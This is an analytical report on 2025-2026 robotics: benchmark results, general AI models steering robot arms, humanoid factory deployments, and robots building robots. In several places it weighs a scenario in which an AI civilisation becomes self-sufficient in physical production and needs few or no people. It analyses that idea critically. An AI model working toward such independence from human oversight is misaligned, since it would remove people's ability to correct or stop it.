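Researchers outside the companies have built tests that can be run on many policies. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare policies in pairs on the same type of robot arm, over more than 600 trials. The evaluators were not limited to a fixed set of tasks or places, so developers could not easily train for the test. But pairwise comparisons produce a ranking, and the top-ranked policy can still fail often.

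*RoboChallenge* (2025) gives success rates on 30 tasks. Its organisers keep ten robots of four types online, and developers send commands to them over the internet. In June 2026, *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reported a 45 per cent success rate for its own policy in the track for general policies, compared with 37 per cent for a policy called DM0. Qwen's developers had first trained their policy on the organisers' demonstrations of the same tasks, so the result tests how many different tasks one policy can do, not whether it can do new ones.

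The BEHAVIOR challenge takes place in simulated homes. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by the winners of the 2025 round, explains that each of the 50 tasks had ten set-ups, in which the robot and the objects started in different positions. The round included no unfamiliar kinds of object and no entirely new tasks. The time limit for each task was twice the length of the average human demonstration. The 2026 round raised the number of tasks to 100 and cut the limit to one and a half times the length of the demonstration.

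BEHAVIOR's main measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it can make a robot look more capable than it is. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes the 2026 runner-up, a "world action model", which predicts what the cameras will see as well as how to move. In validation runs, it scored almost 0.9 out of 1 for putting away toys but finished the task only 40 to 50 per cent of the time. It made microwave popcorn in at least 90 per cent of attempts but never succeeded in making a pizza.

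*RoboDojo*, a benchmark from July 2026, ranks policies on five abilities, including precision and memory. It has 42 simulated tasks and a smaller set on real robots. Its public rankings compare systems from 2025, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, with systems from 2026 on the same tasks.

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, the original 50 tasks (Q-score) | 0.26 | 0.37 (same team), 0.62 (another team) |
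| RoboDojo, simulated tasks (success) | 7% | 19% |
| RoboChallenge, one group of tasks (success) | 21% | 40% |

These scores roughly doubled or tripled in about a year, except that the BEHAVIOR team that competed in both years improved less. That team, which describes its work in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), improved despite having less time per task and using one trained policy instead of four. It came ninth in 2026, finishing 27.3 per cent of attempts over all 100 tasks. The system that scored 0.62, described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), finished 41.4 per cent of 500 attempts. Both teams reported their own scores on published set-ups. The organisers rerun only the leading entries on hidden set-ups.

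Even the best of these policies failed more often than they succeeded on tasks they had trained for, and they often failed late in the task. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo's real robots, π0.5 got at least halfway through a task in 61 per cent of attempts but finished in 17 per cent. Its results were far below those in π0.7's own report. π0.7 is a newer model, but that can account for only part of the difference, because companies choose their own tasks and know their own robots.

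### The data gap

A common explanation for these low scores is that robots have far less data to learn from than language models do. Meta reported training Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 750 million hours, or about 86,000 years, to read them. By comparison, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world movements, or a little over 11 years, according to the title of a 2026 report cited in *ActionCodec2* (2026). Measured in hours, the language model's training data is about 7,500 times as large.

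That ratio depends heavily on the unit. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers to describe each position. At 50 positions a second, 100,000 hours contain about 250 billion numbers, and the language model's 15 trillion tokens are only about 60 times as many. This count overstates the robot data, because an arm's position changes very little in a fiftieth of a second. But comparing hours is also questionable, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement may not be equally useful for training. The gap is large, but nobody knows how much more data robots need.

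Robots could close the data gap by recording their own work. A thousand robots recording ten hours a day, 300 days a year, would take 250 years to collect 750 million hours of data, while 100,000 robots would take two and a half. But companies will buy 100,000 robots only if the robots are already useful.

Another reply is that the content of the data matters more than the number of hours. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings and on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added more and sloppier data with the quality labels, but without the labels, adding data could make the policy worse. They also removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, and performance on new short tasks fell substantially. A policy that had lost a random fifth did much better. A hundred short recordings of different repairs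 would therefore probably teach a robot more about power stations than another thousand hours of laundry.

Policies can also use knowledge from other sources. π0.7 had learned what an air fryer looks like from pictures and human video. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild AI presented policies that they say can learn a task from a single demonstration. If these claims hold for hard tasks, they would support Cotra's premise that AI will need much less data for each physical skill.

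### General AI models at the controls

Some researchers let a general AI model choose a robot's movements without adapting the model to that robot or task. The model's original training may have included some robot data. If newer models do this much better than older ones, gains in general intelligence are carrying over to physical work.

In July 2026, AI models did poorly when they moved a simulated robot arm step by step to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, their employer, and from its rivals. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, finished 5.5 per cent of attempts, and many models finished none. When Mythos Preview could place a cursor on the camera image and read off the distance to that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent.

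None of the models tested could get a simulated humanoid to stand up, even though the researchers paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. Balancing in real time takes about 83 commands a second, 200 to 400 times as many as the 0.2 to 0.4 the models produced. This is why general models usually work with a faster policy that handles the movements.

Berman and colleagues paired general models with a vision-language-action model (VLA) and let them accept, change or replace the movements it proposed. On familiar tasks, every pair did worse than the VLA alone because the general model kept overriding good movements. But on three new tasks that the VLA had never completed, several pairs succeeded at least sometimes, and the pair with Mythos Preview did best.

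Tests with a real robot dog exposed other weaknesses. One model detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the glass until someone stopped it. Another classed a small bin as safely to one side, then walked the dog into it, and the dog dragged the bin along with one leg. None of the models could guide the dog on a lap of the office corridors.

Language models can program robots more easily than they can steer them. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which Anthropic employees without robotics expertise programmed a robot dog, some with Claude's help and some without. In June 2026 the company repeated the tasks with a newer Claude model working largely alone. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude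 Models Beat Human Teams*. The model was about 20 times as fast as the best Claude-assisted human team, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball, according to Anthropic's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026).

### Astra's sudden improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on all 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, 50 times each. Astra received the camera images and output the next position for each gripper, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. It succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts and outscored all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same controls.

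The table compares Astra with DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

| Ability | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes | 31% | 11% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31% | 2% |
| Memory | 39% | 47% |
| Long tasks | 8% | 20% |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 19% |

Astra was much better than the trained policies at working out what to do in unfamiliar situations, but much worse at delicate movements. It arranged blocks to form the largest number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no trained policy passed 5 per cent. It built a tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The comparison slightly favoured Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies had not received.

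The rise from under 1 to over 22 per cent is the best evidence so far for Cotra's expectation that smarter AI will mean more capable robots. The result also fits the data-gap argument better than the overall ranking suggests. Text and pictures from the web can teach a model what a task requires, but they contain little about force and contact, and Astra was weakest on tasks that depend on them.

Astra could also correct itself. Zhang and colleagues retested it on eight set-ups in which it had already managed to pick up an object. It solved all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, four when they reversed the directions of its movement commands, and three when they shifted every movement by an average of 10 centimetres. These numbers are rough because each condition had only eight attempts, but a policy that only repeated learned movements would probably have failed nearly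 every time.

### More time and more examples

A month later, a group calling itself the Joint Research Team raised Astra's success rate on RoboDojo to 81.9 per cent, as reported in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Astra first studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. It could then take up to ten times the usual number of steps, which roughly tripled its success rate because it often noticed a failed grasp and tried again.

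Zhang and colleagues found that Astra did worse with a demonstration, succeeding in 17.9 per cent of 340 matched attempts when given one in pictures and positions and 22.9 per cent without one. When the Joint Research Team gave Astra many demonstrations and time to prepare, its success rate on four tasks with a simulated humanoid rose from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent. Neither result fully supports Cotra's premise about learning, because a single demonstration didn't help and many demonstrations helped mainly when the test closely resembled them.

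General models seem to cope better than VLAs when a familiar test changes. *HexaShell* (2026) compares results on LIBERO-PRO, which alters standard tasks in ways such as moving the objects. The best VLA on the benchmark's public leaderboard succeeds in 53 per cent of attempts, while reported success rates for several systems built around general models are 94 per cent or more. The systems ran on different selections of tasks, so the gap is only approximate.

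It is much harder to give a robot extra attempts outside a simulator. The Joint Research Team also ran Astra on eight kinds of real robot, where overheating motors, safety rules and breakages limited how often it could retry. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but struggled with cloth, precise contact and long jobs. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own real-robot tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

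### Nine models on real arms

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, ran a larger comparison on real hardware. Nine general models each controlled the same pair of arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and storing objects in a small safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Software limited how far an arm could move at once.

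Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4 per cent, most of it from partial credit. The five best models stacked the bowls in at least 70 per cent of attempts, but none of the nine stood up both bottles in any attempt at another task. Many failures were impossible to undo, such as when the robot knocked an object off the table, bumped the safe shut too early or squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own, though it gave at least two other models higher scores than itself.

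Leet and colleagues calculate that the record score doubled every 54 days between July and October, so models released weeks apart differed greatly in how well they controlled the same arms. The doubling can't continue for long on this test, because one more would take the score to 97 per cent. A few months of records are also too few to show whether scores on harder tasks will rise as quickly.

Speed is still expensive. With OpenAI's fastest service, Astra completed 54 small steps an hour, such as putting one object in the safe. Each step cost $4.51, or about $245 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 a step, or about $5.50 an hour, but completed only 14 steps an hour. The lowest cost per step had fallen to a sixth of its July level in under two months, so these prices may soon be out of date.

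Using a general model only where it is needed saves money. The ninth-placed BEHAVIOR team gave Astra 14 tasks that its trained policy did poorly on and left the rest to the policy. On those 14, Astra's Q-score was 0.64 and the policy's was 0.11. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a system that also combined a general model with trained policies finished 37 of 100 attempts at five BEHAVIOR tasks, while π0.5 alone finished 7. Its developers first had to retrain the fast policies on BEHAVIOR's demonstrations, so even with a general model in charge, the robot needed examples of the physical skills.

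## How reliably humanoid robots do paid work

Employers want a robot that can do the same job hundreds of times a day with nobody standing by, while finishing half its attempts may be enough in a laboratory. The best-documented attempt to meet the employers' standard took place in 2025 at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, using humanoids made by the American company Figure.

### Figure 02 at BMW

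The Figure 02 robot worked in a BMW body shop, where machines weld sheet metal into car bodies. It took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, a frame that holds them still for welding. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts and passed them to the main line. The robot had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. BMW Group calls the work physically exhausting.

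Both companies report that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 X3 cars, over about 1,250 hours of running. At three parts per load, it completed about 30,000 loads, or about one per car.

Figure measured the robot against three targets. A full cycle had to take 84 seconds, of which loading could take 37. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of the cycles in a shift. It also had to work without interventions, meaning that nobody paused or reset it during a shift. Neither company says whether the robot met any of these targets.

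Over the 1,250 hours, a load took roughly 150 seconds on average, compared with the target of 84 seconds. At the target speed, the robot would have completed about 53,600 loads in that time, and BMW got little more than half that. The robot itself may not have been slow, because the hours probably include waiting for the line and may include testing.

BMW describes ten months of ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and Figure describes an eleven-month deployment. Ten months of full shifts would total more than 2,100 hours. The 1,250 hours fill only 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, which fits the six months of daily running that Figure mentions. Some of the remaining time went on practice. Del Rey (2025), in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, cites a BMW spokesperson who said the robot worked only outside production hours until some time in March. In February, Figure's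 chief executive, Brett Adcock, had already claimed that a "fleet" was performing "end-to-end operations", but the spokesperson described one robot at a time doing one task. Assembly Magazine (2025) counts two robots over the whole pilot.

The accuracy target allowed a 1 per cent failure rate, which would spoil two or three of the 240 loads in each shift. Unless the robot detected and corrected these mistakes itself, a person would have to, and the robot would miss its target of no interventions. To get through nine shifts out of ten without help, it would need to load correctly about 99.96 per cent of the time. Figure writes that it learned from "every intervention logged", so people presumably stepped in at least occasionally.

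The forearm broke most often. It has three degrees of freedom in a tight space that gets hot. In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm passed signals from the main computer to the wrist motors. Figure removed that board and the moving cables from its next model, whose wrist motors connect directly to the main computer. The company describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were, how long repairs took or how many people did them. Even with no failures, 1,250 hours would be a short test, since the legless Sawyer robot that Brooks mentions ran for 28 times as long.

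### Figure 03's new job

In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that the newer Figure 03 would start work in another part of the plant. Parts arrive there unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. An automated train or transport robot then takes the trolley to the line.

This is harder than loading a welding fixture, because the parts lie in different positions each time and the robot has to keep its balance while pulling a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls the work a "first demonstration". The companies have shown that Figure 03 can do the job, but neither says how many hours it has worked, how fast it works or how often people have to intervene.

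Figure livestreamed its Figure 03 robots sorting about 250,000 parcels in 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to Zee News' *न चाय का ब्रेक, न छुट्टी!*. That is about 1,250 parcels an hour in total, however many robots took part. The claim covers only hardware failures, so the robots may still have dropped parcels or waited for a person to restart their software.

BMW also planned to begin a pilot at its Leipzig plant in summer 2026 with a robot from another supplier, the technology company Hexagon. The robot, AEON, has a human-like body on wheels. BMW wants to use it to assemble batteries and make components.

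### AgiBot's tablet line

AgiBot, a Shanghai company, claims much higher reliability for its G2, which also has a human-like upper body on wheels. Since 16 March 2026, G2 robots have been testing tablets at a Nanchang factory owned by the electronics maker Longcheer. A robot takes a tablet from the line, puts it into a test cabinet, and then sorts the good tablets from the faulty ones. The four tests cover the screen and other media functions, sound, and radio performance, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026).

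In June, AgiBot livestreamed the line for six days. Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* reports that eight robots completed 64,828 tasks on 17,625 tablets, with a success rate of 99.99 per cent by the company's count. It describes 64 hours of continuous work, but 何 (2026), in *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！*, gives 64 hours as the total over the six days, or about 11 hours a day. Over 64 hours, the line averaged about 275 tablets an hour. In April, AgiBot had claimed 310 an hour, with 18 to 20 seconds for each operation (CnTechPost, *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation*, 2026).

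A success rate of 99.99 per cent means about six failures in 64,828 tasks, or one every ten hours on the whole line. This is far better than any robot policy has managed in the laboratory tests, mainly because the job is much more uniform, with each robot moving the same flat object between the same places all day. The first robot took four months to join the line, but the second took only a week, according to AgiBot figures in LeiTech.

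The G2 did less well in a setting with more variety. On 2 and 3 November 2026, six G2s worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store, and two failed the assessment, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). AgiBot staged the event for an audience, so it wasn't a careful experiment. But it used the same model of robot, which suggests that the 99.99 per cent figure depended more on the tablet line than on the robot.

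### Speed compared with a person

AgiBot says the G2 is 80 to 90 per cent as efficient as a human worker on the tablet line. Estimates for other robots are lower. In 2025 the company's wheeled A2-W began moving boxes between assembly stations at a car-parts plant. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports a rate of more than 800 boxes a shift. Yicai Global's *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant* reports the customer's estimate that one robot did 0.7 of a person's work, or the work of 1.4 to 2 people if it ran day and night.

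UBTECH, another Chinese company, has placed its Walker robots in electric car plants and in Foxconn's electronics factories. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, UBTECH aims to raise the robots' productivity to 80 per cent of a person's, so they are presumably less productive than that now. Texas Instruments has bought the latest Walker for its semiconductor plants, which make simpler chips than the ones that run AI models. Chip makers rarely buy humanoids, so the purchase shows interest, but we will need results from the plants to know how useful the robots are.

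Slow robots can still pay for themselves because they can work longer hours than people. At the A2-W's plant, a worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year, and an industry insider put the price of similar robots at 400,000 to 800,000 yuan. A robot that replaced two people would earn back its price in two and a half to five years, and one that replaced 1.4 people would do so in roughly three and a half to seven. Both estimates leave out maintenance, which the customer said requires more highly skilled staff, and both assume that the robot lasts that long. AgiBot expects robots to overtake human productivity in selected fields only from 2030 onwards, according to the roadmap it presented when it declared 2026 "Deployment Year One".

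### Orders that depend on trials

The largest humanoid deployments in the news are mostly plans. In November 2026 the warehouse operator GXO agreed to expand its trials of Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. The new trials begin in 2027 and cover jobs such as picking, packing and moving cases. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The companies have worked together since 2024, so the first deployment under this plan would follow about three years of preparation.

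Humanoid, a British company, plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the factories of Schaeffler, a German maker of bearings and car parts, by 2032. This plan is not evidence of how well the robots perform.

In April 2026, Longcheer had four robots on the tablet line and planned to have 100 by the third quarter, according to 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*. By late June it had eight, so it would have had to add about 30 a month to reach 100 by the end of September.

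Bigger fleets exist, but they may do quite different work. Nearly 500 AgiBot robots work regularly at a Chimelong theme park in China, according to 天极网's *智元创新日发布Worken，具身智能开始从“能干活”走向“算产出”*. A robot can be commercially successful at greeting visitors without being reliable enough to repair a pump.

### How small failure rates add up

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will fail nearly one in five 20-step jobs if one failed step ruins the job. Its chance of getting all 20 steps right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent.

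If each robot needs one intervention an hour and each intervention takes five minutes, one attendant can mind at most 12 robots. The practical limit is lower because robots sometimes stop at the same time. In a standard queueing model with random stoppages and repairs that average five minutes, about 2.4 of the 12 robots are out of action on average, and most of those are waiting for the attendant to finish with another robot.

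The table combines the two examples. Each job has 20 steps and takes five minutes, a shift lasts ten hours, and an attendant spends five minutes on each failed job.

| Success per step | Jobs completed | Failures per robot per shift | Most robots one attendant can mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2.4 | 50 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.24 | 500 |

With each additional nine of reliability, an attendant can mind about ten times as many robots. If Cotra's AI civilisation had a million robots at work, it would need 200,000 attendants at any moment in the first row and 2,000 in the last. It would still need people in the last row, but so few that her worry about a small group of coerced people or defectors would become relevant.

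A robot can also reach the lower rows by noticing and retrying failed steps, without becoming more precise. If it catches every failure and gets one more try, 99 per cent success per step becomes 99.99 per cent. Extra attempts helped GPT-6 Astra in simulation for the same reason, but they can't help once a robot has dropped a tablet and cracked the screen.

### Remote operators

Teleoperation is human work, but counting only the people on the factory floor leaves it out. If remote operators had to steer each of 100 robots for 10 per cent of the time, the company would need at least ten operators.

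Brooks's complaint about teleoperated demonstrations is a reason to check whether people also control robots remotely during paid work. Figure defines an intervention as a person pausing or resetting the robot, which doesn't clearly include taking over its movements. There is no evidence that anyone steered the robots in Spartanburg or Nanchang remotely, but a livestream can't rule it out because viewers see only the robot. Control logs could show whether anyone did.

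In April, AgiBot said the G2 could work around the clock without any human intervention. 紫牛新闻 later wrote that the robot needed no *continuous* intervention, which would still allow a person to help several times a day.

### Batteries, repairs and barriers

Battery life no longer looks like a serious obstacle to factory work. AgiBot (2026) claimed up to eight hours of operation for its full-size A3 Ultra, which can recharge itself or take a fresh battery. UBTECH's Walker S2 changes its own battery and can work almost without a break, and Figure 03 charges wirelessly. A robot that ran for eight hours and then charged for two would still work 80 per cent of the time, and the employer could cover the gap with a spare robot or battery without adding a person to the shift.

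The robots in these deployments load, carry and sort, but people maintain and repair them, and these technicians cost more than the workers whose jobs the robots do. Makers are trying to reduce the need for repairs, Figure with its new wrist and AgiBot with liquid cooling for joints that run continuously and sealed joints for dirty or wet places. These changes address likely causes of failure, but only years of use will show how much longer the robots last.

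Safety rules also affect how much human time a breakdown takes. Figure 02 placed parts in an enclosed cell with welding arms. If it dropped a panel, a technician would normally have to make the cell safe before going in, and the welding arms would stand idle. A five-minute repair can therefore lose much more than five minutes of one robot's output. Agility's Digit, which is contracted to move containers in a Spanx clothing warehouse, also works apart from people.

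Brooks's warning about falls applies less to wheeled robots, although their arms can still hit someone. Business Today reports that the wheeled G2 robots worked alongside Longcheer's employees. Brooks also forecast that robots called humanoids would have wheels, and the two AgiBot machines with the best figures already do.

### Numbers that would show people leaving

AgiBot proposed a way to measure robots' output in October 2026. It calls the unit the Worken, from "work" and "token", and AgiBot (2026) defines it as:

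Worken = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output compared with a benchmark

The benchmark can be a human worker doing the same task. If all eight robots on the tablet line worked without help for the full 64 hours at 85 per cent of human output, they would score 8 × 64 × 0.85, or about 435, which is roughly the work one person would do in 435 hours.

This measure is much better than counting robots sold, because it leaves out machines in storage and time under human control. But it doesn't subtract the hours people spend keeping the robots going. If two attendants stood by throughout those 64 hours, they would put in 128 hours for 512 robot-hours, or 250 human hours per 1,000 robot-hours. If the line instead needed only one four-hour visit from a technician, the figure would be about 8. The Worken score and the success rate could be the same in both cases.

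The most informative number would be human hours per 1,000 robot-hours, including attendants, remote operators, technicians and engineers wherever they work. Employers would also have to report how much acceptable work the robots did, since a robot that moves very slowly may rarely need help. To judge repairs, we would need the average running time between breakdowns and the time a person spends fixing each one. A steady fall in human hours at the same factory, without a fall in output, would be good evidence that the work needed fewer people.

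The count has to include the work of setting up new jobs. AgiBot says it can retrain the G2 for a change of product on the tablet line within four hours, but that is a small change to a job the robot already does. The first robot's four months are a better guide to how long an entirely new job takes to set up. If engineers need four months for each of the 5,000 kinds of task in the earlier made-up supply chain, one team would need about 1,700 years, and 100 teams would need 17 years. Engineers could reuse much of what they learned, as they did with the second robot, but how much they can reuse on a different job is still unknown.

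## How much of a robot is made by robots

Robot makers can try out their robots in their own factories. In September 2026 UBTECH, which makes the Walker humanoids, opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, and announced that robots were building robots there. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita described machines entering a cycle of self-copying. The robots at work in 2026 mostly carry boxes. "Robots building robots" can describe that work when it happens in a robot factory, but it can also describe a robot that could build its own copy from raw materials, which would let robots multiply without any more people.

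### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

*每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work. UBTECH's wheeled Cruzr robots unload and stack boxes, feed parts to the workstations and move materials, using 3D cameras to adjust when a box has shifted. In final assembly, the unfinished robot sits on a stand that rotates 360 degrees. Robot arms and power-assist manipulators help fit the heavy parts, and a tightening system supplies each screw, sets the force and records the result.

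A power-assist manipulator normally carries the weight of a part while a worker guides it into place, so people probably do much of the fitting. *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes the robot arms as helping workers drive screws and finish parts. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* reports that workers and special-purpose machines still do much of the precise assembly, and that no humanoid builds another from start to finish. However, company officials cited by Khaama Press say that robots with cameras and touch sensors also pick up and install small components. These accounts are compatible if those robots are fixed arms.

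UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work robots do. *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm* adds that the company has not fully disclosed how long its robots run, how often people intervene or what maintenance costs. It also says that a UBTECH research system for unloading goods succeeded 75 per cent of the time in the laboratory. Unloading is one of the Cruzr robots' main jobs at the plant, though the plant may use a better system.

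The slogan is still partly true, because the plant both makes and uses Cruzr robots. The robots there help to produce more Cruzr robots, much as a lorry delivering parts to a lorry factory helps to produce more lorries.

UBTECH says that the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. The two figures fit together if the line runs for about one shift a day:

10,000 robots × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,670 hours

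At one robot every 10 minutes, UBTECH's line would make 10,000 robots a year by running 6 hours and 40 minutes a day for 250 working days. Running nonstop all year, it would make more than 52,000. Planning for a single shift suggests that the line needs people, though it could equally mean that UBTECH doesn't expect to sell more robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the line could make in 23 such shifts. The 10-minute rate and the annual output of 10,000 are both design targets, as Sözcü points out, so neither shows what the plant has made.

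At full speed, the plant finishes a robot every ten minutes, but each robot takes far longer to make. Tests alone take more than four hours, according to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, so at least 24 robots would be on test at once. Each robot also contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds. At that rate, the plant would have to drive a screw every 0.3 seconds. If one screw takes five seconds, about 17 screwdrivers would have to work without a pause. A system that sets the force automatically could prevent mistakes while a worker still drives the screws.

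### XPeng's automated line

XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, started a production line for its IRON humanoid on 8 September 2026. The first robot completed automated final assembly and walked off the line by itself, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has automated more than 80 per cent of the line's "core processes".

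That percentage doesn't measure how much labour the machines save. Suppose a line has ten core processes, and people used to spend five minutes on each of eight and an hour on each of the other two. If machines take over the eight short ones, the company has automated 80 per cent of its processes but only a quarter of the work (40 of 160 minutes). Jobs that the company doesn't class as core, perhaps unpacking parts or repairing the line, would not affect the figure.

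XPENG (2026) calls the line automated but gives no staffing figure. In November the company's chairman, He Xiaopeng, described a "fully automated assembly line", according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). XPENG's engineers designed the line to complete one IRON every 2.5 minutes at full capacity. At that rate, it would make 40,000 robots in the 1,670 hours that UBTECH needs for 10,000. Mass production was not due to start until January 2027, so there is no full year of output to compare with these plans. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that in September the company did not reveal the line's current output or how much testing came before the robot's walk.

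Even a fully automated line would not mean that IRONs make IRONs, because IRONs can't yet build or repair the line. The robot's first job will be to guide customers around XPeng's showrooms, and He admits that its hands are still at an early stage. Nearly 10,000 people from XPeng's car business have also been supporting the robot's development. Most of them presumably don't assemble anything, but a self-sufficient AI would have to do their work too whenever it needed a new robot model or production line.

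### Factories full of people

1X, a California company, is more open about its dependence on people. 1X (2026) says its plant in Hayward employs more than 200 people and can build 10,000 NEO home robots a year. If 200 people each work 1,800 hours a year, they provide 360,000 hours, or 36 hours per robot at full capacity. The figure would be higher if the plant made fewer robots.

Those 36 hours cover more than final assembly. 1X makes its own motors, batteries, structural parts and sensors, and automated machines wind the copper coils for the motors. The main computer comes from the chip company Nvidia. NEOs don't help build other NEOs, although the company hopes they eventually will, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026). The founder, Bernt Børnich, said to expand as it wants, the company needs "a lot of hands that know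 how to help build".

Unitree, one of the biggest Chinese robot makers, also relies mostly on manual work. Chen (2026), in *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, describes seeing one or two automated lines in the building that makes its motors and a floor full of people at old-fashioned winding machines. Unitree had published a video of a humanoid doing assembly in its factory and called it "an actual deployment". But its prospectus for investors, which Chen cites, calls the project a pilot and describes assembly as "currently mainly manual". (Chen runs a robotics company himself and argues that Western companies will build the robots that make robots, so he has a reason to stress this.)

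Unitree's accounts help explain why. In 2025, direct labour made up about 8 per cent of the cost of making its robots, and materials about 82 per cent. Halving the labour would therefore save only about 4 per cent of the cost. The company expects a new motor line to reduce the labour in each motor by 57 per cent but the cost of one robot model by just 1.7 per cent. Chen adds that the product changes every year, which would quickly make specialised machinery obsolete.

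This is a problem for Cotra's premise that companies have strong reasons to automate their own production. A Chinese robot maker that can easily hire assemblers has much less to gain from automation than the chip makers she had in mind. The incentive would be stronger in the United States, where the same labour would make up about 40 per cent of the cost, Chen estimates.

Agile Robots, a German company, has gone further than most in using robots to build robots. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* that robots assemble other robots in its Munich factory, but people still build the hands and do the final assembly. Robots would need good hands of their own to do the hand assembly.

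### FANUC's dark factories

Robots were making robots decades before anyone sold a useful humanoid. In the early 1980s FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, opened a plant near Mount Fuji where robots fed metal to machine tools through the night while one person watched from a control room. People assembled the parts during the day. The magazine Business 2.0 reported that by 2003 FANUC's robots were building about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. FANUC could turn off the lights, heating and air conditioning while they worked.

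A lights-out factory is one that runs with nobody on the floor. People still design the products, program and install the machines, bring in materials, replace worn tools and deal with breakdowns, but they don't have to be there all the time. Suppose a factory like FANUC's makes 1,500 robots in 30 days, and then ten people spend two eight-hour days servicing it. That is 160 hours of work, or about six minutes per robot. The owner has got rid of almost all the labour, but production would stop in the second month if those ten people never came back.

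FANUC's example also counts against the idea that growth must take off once robots build robots. Its robots have helped build robots for more than 40 years, and the company has made only as many as its customers wanted, using parts and materials from other firms. Its usual product, the industrial arm, is also much easier to assemble than a humanoid. A typical arm has six joints, while XPeng's IRON humanoid has 76 degrees of freedom.

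### Closure

FANUC's plant lacks closure, the ability to make everything it would need to copy itself. Closure is usually a matter of degree. A factory that can make 90 per cent of what goes into a second factory has a closure of 90 per cent.

John von Neumann, the mathematician, worked out the logic of self-copying in the late 1940s. He imagined a machine surrounded by a supply of simple parts and carrying a tape that described its own design. The machine would copy itself in three steps:

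1. A constructor reads the tape and builds everything it describes, which is a new constructor, a new copying device and a new controller.
2. The copying device duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
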